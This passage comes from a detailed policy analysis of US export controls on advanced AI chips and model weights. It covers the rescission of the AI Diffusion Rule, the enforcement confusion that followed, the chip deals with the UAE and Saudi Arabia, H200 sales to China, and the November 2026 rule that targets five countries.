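BIS did not publish an estimate of what companies would spend to meet these conditions. For the 2024 program, BIS expected ten applications, and the Federal Register notice gives an average of 29.4 minutes to file each one. That figure does not include guards, assessors or building work. For the whole AI Diffusion Rule, BIS again counted only paperwork, with an estimated 800 additional submissions.

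The cost of compliance would have varied widely among companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already ran services approved at the FedRAMP High level for the US government, so they had the staff and procedures but would have had to extend them to sites abroad. A Malaysian operator with no American government customers would have had little reason to seek that approval before. It might also have had to replace Chinese networking equipment and compete with other applicants for the few qualified assessors.

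BIS argued that exporting advanced AI models, or the chips used to make them, to any foreign country increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer has passed a review and the country is an ally with strong export controls. The argument is strongest for model weights. An inventory can reveal that a chip is missing, but not that someone has copied a model's weights, because the originals are still there. No government can recall a stolen copy, so the data center's own security is the main protection.

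The case for these conditions is weaker when customers rent chips under a false identity. Guards and windowless walls don't stop a Chinese military supplier from renting through a company registered in Singapore. The operator has to find out who is behind the order, and BIS gave it little guidance on how. BIS was more explicit a year later in its terms for chip sales to China, which require buyers to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

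### Judging the company and judging its country

Most of the 19 paragraphs covered things a company could change, such as its locks, suppliers and hiring. Approval was fairer than a country rating in this respect, because a careful operator could benefit from its own efforts. With approval, the Malaysian company could have received all 60,000 of its H100s.

But approval still depended partly on the host country. The AI Diffusion Rule kept the 2024 provision requiring the committee to consider that country's export controls, and neither rule set a standard for those controls. If either Malaysia or the United States ended their arrangement, BIS could withdraw the company's approval even if the company had done nothing wrong. The company also had to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, but it could do little if its own government decided to take them.

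The country lists also affected how BIS judged the company itself. For example, an engineer who had once worked for a Lebanese ministry needed an escort to enter the server hall because Lebanon was in Country Group D:5, but one who had worked for a Saudi ministry could enter alone, subject to the usual vetting.

However good its security was, the Malaysian company would not have had the same rights as a Tier 1 competitor. It could not store the weights of the largest unpublished models at a site that it both owned and ran in Malaysia, but a German company could have stored them at a neighboring site with the same guards and FedRAMP assessment. A Cambodian company could not apply at all while Cambodia was in D:5, regardless of its safeguards.

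In Frankfurt, the same German company could have bought any number of chips under the Tier 1 exception without complying with any of the 19 paragraphs. It would have had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 only if it wanted to receive the largest unpublished models there under the exception.

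## Why was the three-tier rule withdrawn, and what law applied afterwards?

No company had to meet these conditions. After four months of objections from chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. But BIS left the rule's text in the regulations until November 2026, and until then companies could not always tell which license requirements still applied.

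### The suppliers' objections

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, opposed the rule from the start. It argued that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership in technology, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). When BIS dropped the rule, Nvidia predicted the change would create American jobs, lead to new infrastructure built with American products and reduce the trade deficit.

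Microsoft's complaint was narrower. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, argued that customers in Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting enough American chips. He asked the government to drop the limits on quantity but keep the security standards for data centers, which Microsoft could have met more easily than most of its competitors.

The ceilings would have reduced Nvidia's sales only if customers who reached them had gone without more computing power or bought Chinese chips. A Polish company that could not import more chips could instead have rented computing power from an American cloud company in Poland, which would probably have bought its chips from Nvidia too.

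In the short term, Chinese chips were a poor substitute. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military kept buying Nvidia chips while it ran a growing share of Huawei processors. FDD takes this as a sign that China had no domestic alternative to high-end Nvidia chips. The suppliers' argument is stronger for later years, because steady orders from 150 countries could have helped Huawei pay for better chips.

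### The governments' objections

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day BIS released the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They argued that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits was in America's interest. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also criticized the rule.

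The rule split the EU's single market, in which goods move freely, by leaving 17 of the 27 members in Tier 2. Under the EAR, shipping servers from Germany to Poland is a reexport. For a large order, the German seller would have needed an American license, and the chips would have counted against Poland's allocation. The headquarters test would have given European companies a reason to put both their data centers and their head offices in the ten Tier 1 members.

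Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies as background to the decision to drop the rule. The governments placed in Tier 2 had little to argue against, because BIS had never published its reasons for placing any of them there. Poland, for example, could argue that it was a loyal ally but had no way to show that BIS had misjudged its customs checks.

### The case for the rule

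BIS presented the rule as offering access in exchange for security. In its official summary, it said that the wider controls were necessary for national security and that the new exceptions and approvals would make it easier to send chips to buyers who raised no concerns. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that countries and companies that accepted security measures would get the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

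The drafters also wanted to limit China's use of computing power in other countries, according to Miller & Chevalier. A ceiling on Malaysia's chips would at least have limited how much computing power a Chinese company could rent there from unapproved companies. But BIS could have restricted the rentals directly, as it did in 2026.

Two leading AI developers wanted to keep the tiers but change them. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed expanding Tier 1 to include many more countries and using Tier 2 for countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach China. In April, Anthropic supported the limits but asked BIS to let Tier 2 countries with secure data centers import more chips under agreements between governments. It also asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit.

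Both companies stood to gain from limits on their foreign competitors' clusters, but their proposals would have made a country's treatment depend more on things it could change. Under OpenAI's version, a government could have asked what its record was and how to improve it. The January rule gave governments no way to do this.

### The announcement of May 2025

BIS gave its reasons in a short press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission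 and, later, a replacement.

The complaint about downgrading was fair for countries such as Poland and Switzerland, but not for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, where the rule would have made small orders easier.

The press release came in two versions. In a PDF dated 12 May, BIS wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission. On the web page dated 13 May, it wrote that the department had "announced" one, which a reader could take to mean that the rule was already gone. The department later explained that it had only started the process.

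The research company Kharon describes three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. In one, BIS warned that supplying chips or cloud services to train AI models for Chinese companies might require a license if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In another, it listed 11 warning signs of diversion, such as a delivery address in a residential area, and seven checks for sellers to carry out.

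The third document covered Huawei's Ascend chips, which BIS suspected Huawei had made with American technology without permission. BIS warned that even storing or servicing them could break US law. It was therefore trying to discourage buyers everywhere from using these chips, just as it lifted the limits that American suppliers said would drive buyers to them.

### A rule in force without enforcement

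A US agency has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. Until it does, the old text remains law, even if a press release has announced the repeal. BIS planned to issue the repeal by 30 September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, but took seven weeks longer. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) reports that BIS had also sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February and withdrawn it in March.

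During this time the license requirements in the regulations often differed from those BIS enforced:

| Transaction | Under the text | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s for a Polish company in Warsaw | License, counted against Poland's allocation | No license |
| 10,000 H100s for a Saudi company in Riyadh | License, counted against Saudi Arabia's allocation | License, under the 2023 rules |
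| 10,000 H100s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License | In dispute until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it required a license |
| Unpublished weights of one of the largest models, sent to a Polish company | License | No license |

Companies that relied on the announcement took a legal risk because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out. In principle, a later administration could have pursued a seller until June 2030 for an unlicensed shipment to Warsaw in June 2025.

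The seller could have answered that it had relied on BIS's own statement. Pillsbury thought this argument was available but might not work, and it advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule. Later owners of the chips had a similar worry, because the EAR also prohibited knowingly reselling or servicing goods exported in violation of the rules.

### Whether the press release was itself a rule

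In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and to GAO before they take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject a rule.

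GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, treating the announcement as two separate decisions. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a rule, because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But the order not to enforce the existing text already counted as one, since it set future policy for every exporter.

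The Commerce Department had argued that neither decision was final, citing a court's test for when an agency action is final enough for a company to sue. GAO replied that the test concerned private lawsuits, not Congress's power to oversee agencies. The department had told its staff to stop enforcing the rule and planned no further step for that order, which was neither a draft nor a proposal for public comment.

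The department also argued that it was only deciding how to use its enforcement staff, which agencies do all the time. GAO had accepted this reasoning before. In 2024, for example, it decided that the Department of Education's 12-month pause on penalties for missed student loan payments was not a rule Congress had to review, because borrowers still owed the money, interest kept growing and the penalties would return.

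The AI Diffusion Rule also remained law, but GAO distinguished the two cases because the Commerce Department was acting as if the rule no longer existed, for all companies and with no plan to resume enforcement. The department had also written that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which supported GAO's view because a decision about staff assignments would not normally have that effect.

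GAO concluded that the permissions the rule had created also no longer worked in practice. The rule's text allowed a Saudi university to buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but the university could not safely use that exception after the announcement, because BIS had said what it would not enforce but had not addressed permissions.

The decision changed little because GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and BIS had not submitted the non-enforcement policy when Pillsbury wrote about the case. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Rejecting the policy would in effect have revived the three tiers, but Congress would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

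### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The most serious confusion was about the 2023 headquarters test, which covered Chinese-owned and other D:5 buyers. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved this test into the section that contained the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains.

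BIS answered more than a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers still needed a license for Chinese-owned buyers in any country, because that requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS would not enforce the worldwide requirement for other buyers, so it enforced the same provision on sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany but not on sales to a German company. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

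An anonymous paper claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington just before the guidance appeared. Freifeld and Potkin, who saw the paper, reported for Reuters that one person in the chip industry estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported through the gap. That estimate comes from a single unnamed source, but even 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would have a TPP of 3.6 billion, more than four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Tier 2 country receive under license in three years.

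A BIS spokesperson said that the bureau had only clarified requirements in place since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed and wrote that Chinese companies had very likely bought chips "at scale". Administration officials were also divided over whether their policy had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. On 2 June, Senators Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the best American chips reach Chinese companies.

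Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring a license for such sales. This makes it less likely that Nvidia sold chips directly to Chinese subsidiaries, but it is weaker evidence about independent companies that build and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that officials were worried about those servers, and gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have bought them.

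The Next Web describes such purchases as legal, while FDD calls the sales illicit. FDD's reading fits the regulations better, because they still contained the worldwide license requirement, which covered every buyer, including Chinese subsidiaries. But a seller had a reasonable defense, because BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and had mentioned no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. The announcement was confusing, and BIS took more than a year to publish a one-page clarification.

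The guidance did not take chips away from anyone who already had them. Genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". FDD wanted BIS to start withdrawing Chinese companies' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully.

McGuire pointed to a second gap, concerning chips that Chinese companies design and have made in Taiwan through front companies. BIS had issued a separate rule on this in January 2025, and Miller & Chevalier confirm that it stayed in effect. Under that rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class unless the foundry can show otherwise. The presumption probably had little effect when the customer was in a country such as Singapore, where BIS was no longer enforcing a license requirement for that class.

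### What BIS removed and what it kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its new controls. It wrote that the rule "has never been enforced" and that the rescission formalized the May 2025 announcement. The rescission ended the worldwide license requirement and restored the older requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to the text of the regulations. The 2023 headquarters test still applied.

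An investor newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, goes through the deletions section by section. BIS removed:

- the lists of favored countries and the limits on how many chips each country could license
- the exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and for small orders
- the system for approving data centers, including the ceilings for approved companies
- all controls on model weights, including those on models trained abroad with American chips

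The last deletion went further than Nvidia's or the European Commission's objections, which were mainly about chips. After it, a developer needed no license under these rules to send the weights of its most capable unpublished model to a company in Poland. The security requirements for data centers also ended, although Microsoft had asked the government to keep such standards.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the rule: the exception for companies that design, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that reach, BIS can add a license requirement for another country without first extending its authority over chips sent there, and it did so for five countries on the day it repealed the tiers.

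## What did governments give in return for chips under the deals that followed?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each negotiated their own terms, which openly included investment in the United States. Under the three-tier system, both would have been in Tier 2, with the same allocation as Malta. On 13 May 2025, in Riyadh, President Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States. On 15 May, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the tiers, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for the largest AI campus outside the United States.

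### The agreement with the UAE

The Commerce Department's official four-paragraph announcement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, outlines the deal. The United States would support a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that met "robust US security standards". The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and a working group would monitor progress. The announcement does not specify how many chips are involved or which security standards apply.

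The Commerce Department's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus, which would cover ten square miles and draw five gigawatts of power, starting with one. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, would build it, and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to work on better checks of customers' identities.

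In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. The matching investment was new, since the assurances governments could give under the AI Diffusion Rule had concerned security, not money. It was in addition to a general promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

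Security mattered to Washington because the UAE had close ties to China, and those ties had limited its access to chips under President Biden. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, promised that approved Emirati organizations would follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols" under an arrangement he called a Regulated Technology Environment (Combs, 2025, *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*).

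The most specific safeguard made public since then is a tracking system that G42 is testing. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the system would let American officials see, in real time, which customers are using the American chips in G42's clusters. If it works, it would show who is renting computing power, which an inspector cannot learn by counting chips in a server hall. But this description comes from one party to the deal, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised the system, called it "a voluntary framework", which suggests that G42 could stop using it.

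### How many chips the UAE could buy

Sources told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, reported that G42 would keep 20 percent of them. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated that the finished campus could power up to 2.5 million B200 chips, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

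The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Tier 2 country license 790 million total processing performance (TPP) over three years. The table counts each chip as a B200, with a TPP of 36,000, which may understate the TPP of newer chips.

| | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with a Tier 2 country's three-year allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished campus, Heim's estimate | 2.5 million | 90 billion | 114 times |
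| Reported quota for the UAE, per year | 500,000 | 18 billion | 23 times |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 4.6 times |
| Licensed for G42 in November 2025 | 35,000 | 1.26 billion | 1.6 times |

The comparison is fairest for G42's own chips, because chips owned by Microsoft or Amazon would not have counted against the UAE's allocation if those companies had universal approval, though the 7 percent limit would still have applied. With national approval, G42 could have owned about 140,000 B200s by 2027. Under the reported quota, it would have passed that ceiling in the second year.

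The first license was much smaller than the reports had suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even so, G42's license alone covered more computing power than the whole UAE could have licensed under the AI Diffusion Rule without assurances.

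BIS was again applying the 2023 rules, under which officials were supposed to presume approval for buyers like G42. The license still took six months, which gave the US government time to press for other terms. The delay shows how much room for bargaining a license requirement leaves, even when the written policy favors the buyer.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still undecided when it announced the sale.

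### A better rating for the UAE, with a list of companies

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into the partner group A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The UAE's entries in the country group table are blank for all four international export control arrangements, so BIS put it in A:5 for reasons other than membership in them.

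On its own, the move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only in D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries outside the partner groups. BIS therefore wrote the UAE into the requirement by name and exempted a list of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

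These buyers could now receive any number of advanced AI chips without a license. An ordinary Emirati company still needed one, so the better country rating did little to help it get AI chips.

A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which sat on the committee that reviewed data centers under the 2024 program, have no formal part in the decision. BIS promised a case-by-case assessment of American interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but set no standard like FedRAMP High.

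The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. Mattone (2026) writes in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, that G42 has to become American within nine months. This slightly overstates the requirement, since BIS could renew the approval, but G42 is taking the deadline seriously. Its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, citing Bloomberg. The AI Diffusion Rule included ownership checks but never required foreign companies to become American.

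The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's export controls, the presence of an American export control officer in the country, the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), and Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". The notice does not explain where that figure comes from. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American data centers.

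The UAE got more than chips, because the rule also let approved buyers get some military items, satellites and nuclear power equipment without a license, and lifted restrictions on American support for the country's drone programs. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the rule also reduced the number of Emirati investments that investors must report to the US government for security review.

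### What has reached Abu Dhabi

The ambassador confirmed in May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the first Nvidia chips had arrived, but did not say how many. The embassy expected the campus to open its first 500 megawatts in 2026. By early December, G42's data center company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts and, at Heim's ratio, could power up to about 100,000 B200s.

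The rest of the campus may not follow the original plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces named the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, as a target in a video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want to spread the computing over smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defenses. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Public debate about the deal had focused on chips leaking to China, and few of the published terms address an attack on the buildings.

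### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's deal initially had the larger headline figure for new investment, at $600 billion. The commitment described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) covers energy, defense, technology and minerals, so it was not payment for chips alone. The same month, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, founded the AI startup Humain, and Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 advanced chips (Rogelberg, *Nvidia's huge deal with AI startup Humain*, 2025).

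The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI agreement when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that November. Saudi Arabia would get access to American systems and protect them from use by adversaries, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025). Saudi Arabia also raised its investment promise to nearly $1 trillion. Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and hours later the Commerce Department approved 35,000, about 6 percent of that number.

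There is reason to doubt the investment promise. Hancock puts the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main investment fund, at $900 billion, which is less than the kingdom has promised to invest in the United States. The fund has also told its companies to rely less on state money, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal. Humain is now looking for outside investors and plans to sell shares to the public by 2029.

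Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in December 2025, as Arabian Business reported, months before the UAE confirmed its own. Humain plans to build 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030, and in September 2026 it insisted it was on schedule, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. Hancock also reports that in October Humain and Nvidia announced a project of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts. It is due to start by the end of the year, with large-scale installation planned from mid-2027. One Nvidia cluster already runs work for the Ministry of Commerce, but Middle East AI News, a regional newsletter, calls it a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build. Humain also runs AI systems on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

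Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, and Humain still needs licenses. BIS has not explained the difference, but Saudi ties to China are one possible reason. Fortune (2025) mentions defense technology agreements with China and the oil company Aramco's use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though running a Chinese model on an American chip does not send the chip to China. Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the consultancy McLarty Associates, thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If he is right, other companies are trying to meet the UAE's terms before anyone has asked them to.

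### American finance, and agreements with other governments

Most countries cannot offer a trillion dollars, and for them the administration has a program in which the US government helps to pay. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications for a particular country or region. If the department selects a package, the group gets priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

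The program does not waive export controls. A package for Vietnam would still need licenses for its chips, although the companies could ask for help in getting them. In October 2025 the department published a request for comments in the Federal Register on whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries or companies, and what its criteria and benefits should be. It received 238 responses. A status with published criteria would have addressed the main complaint about Tier 1, which no country could apply to join.

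In an August 2025 joint statement on its trade agreement with the United States, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once these were in place. The statement applies equally to all 27 EU members, which the AI Diffusion Rule had split between two tiers. Neither side made a firm commitment, and the EU does not buy most of Europe's chips itself.

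Pax Silica, a group the State Department set up to secure AI supply chains, is looser still. The UAE signed its declaration on 14 January 2026. The embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as other members, and mentions no chip quota or license exemption for joining. The UAE did not move to A:5 until almost six months later, and BIS did not cite Pax Silica among its reasons. Membership may help a government's case, but it has not replaced a deal with the Commerce Department.

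### The draft rule of February 2026

For a few weeks in early 2026, the administration seemed ready to replace these separate deals with general rules. On 26 February, the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, quotes the official description, which says BIS would repeal "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad.

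BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later. The withdrawal became public on 13 March without an explanation. The same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) predicted that a revised version would follow soon, but none appeared before November, when BIS repealed nearly the whole AI Diffusion Rule. Without general rules, governments had to infer from the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's experience what Washington might want from them.

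### Chips for China at a 25 percent tariff

China was in Tier 3 and remains in Country Group D:5, yet in January 2026 BIS made it possible for Chinese companies to buy chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (15,824) but more and faster memory, but not the more powerful B200.

The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions. The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test all or a sample of the chips in each shipment. The buyer must describe its physical security and screen its customers. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

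The policy also caps the total computing power of a given product sent to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, with a total TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times what Poland could have licensed in three years under the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US government collects its share of the sales through a tariff. President Trump announced in December that he would allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the country first. In the same week as the new policy, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes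 on exports, which may be why the government uses an import tariff.

China's government promised nothing under this policy. The obligations fall on the seller and the buyer, and the money goes to the US Treasury. The requirement to ship from the United States also means that BIS may approve H200s for a company in Shanghai after a case-by-case review, but still presumes it will deny the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

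BIS has published more about what Chinese buyers must do to get H200 chips than about what it required of G42 or Humain in 2025.

### The case for negotiating with each country

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the United States gains more by bargaining over chip exports than by rationing them by formula. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the UAE agreement as a way to extend American technology to an important partner, with "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and treats the November 2025 approvals as a precedent for later ones.

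The UAE provides the best evidence that this works. G42 agreed to build its tracking system and is discussing a sale to American owners, neither of which the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. The April 2027 deadline, which a Tier 1 country would not have faced, also gives BIS a natural point to ask for more.

Negotiated terms can also fit what a country has to offer. The Gulf states have the money, energy and land that American developers need. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises the network equipment maker Cisco, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without such partners. Soliman argues that Gulf data centers built on American technology will compete with China's in Africa and South Asia. The embassy publishes both men's comments to support its case, and Cisco sells equipment to Humain, but these interests don't affect whether the commercial argument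 is sound.

Speed is a weaker argument. The first announced licenses took six months, and the UAE took a year to confirm a delivery. Companies seeking national approval under the AI Diffusion Rule might have waited just as long if they first needed an agreement between governments. Small orders, however, would not have needed a license.

### Secrecy, unequal treatment and the question of payment

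The Commerce Department has not published the Gulf companies' security conditions, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies are meeting them. This matters most for rented computing power. Mattone reports that critics fear G42 could rent its capacity to China. The July 2026 rule requires every end user of the license-free chips to be an approved organization, but BIS had held since 2009 that a cloud customer does not receive the chips, so the requirement may not have covered renters. G42's tracking system might detect them, and its license might include conditions that cover them.

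Tailoring terms to each country also makes them unequal. Vietnam, which needs licenses for AI chips too, has no fund that could pay for data centers in the United States as large as the ones it builds at home. A small country with excellent customs checks and little money has less to bargain with than a rich one with poor checks. The AI Diffusion Rule's uniform allocation was unfair in a different way, but every government could at least look up its allocation.

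The objection to payment is that it does not prevent chips from being diverted. A data center that the UAE finances in Texas does not make it harder to smuggle a server out of Abu Dhabi. Such investments could plausibly deter a government from deliberately cheating, because a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States has a lot to lose if it is caught helping China. They are less likely to deter a reseller or a dishonest employee. The 25 percent tariff on chips for China does not create even this deterrent, because a buyer that has paid it loses nothing further by breaking the rules.

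Critics also see a conflict of interest. One sentence in the July 2026 rule commits BIS to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. The rule gives no reason for singling the company out. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which is linked to the Trump family. CNBC reported the provision and the investment in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

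The White House has repeatedly denied that the president's family businesses create conflicts of interest, saying his children manage his assets in a trust. The public record does not show that the investment influenced the rule. MGX is also a major investor in American AI, which alone could explain the favorable treatment. If the criteria had been published, anyone could have compared MGX's application with them.

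Congress has little control over these deals because the executive branch grants the licenses. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defense bill, and Hancock reports that Gulf governments worried that further approvals would become harder to get.

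## Which countries does the November 2026 rule single out, and on what grounds?

While G42 and Humain waited for their first licenses, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil could import as many H100s as it could pay for, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement. That ended on 19 November 2026, when the document that repealed the three tiers also required a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS described as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also required a license for chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Following Executive Order 14434, BIS now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence" to describe the same chips.

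### What buyers in the five countries now need

The requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company that sells its H100 servers to another Malaysian company needs an American license too. Washington can approve or refuse each transaction, so the requirement is not a ban, as Queiroz (2026) explains in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) makes the requirement sound harsher, with a subheading that says the listed countries will be unable to get the more advanced chip models.

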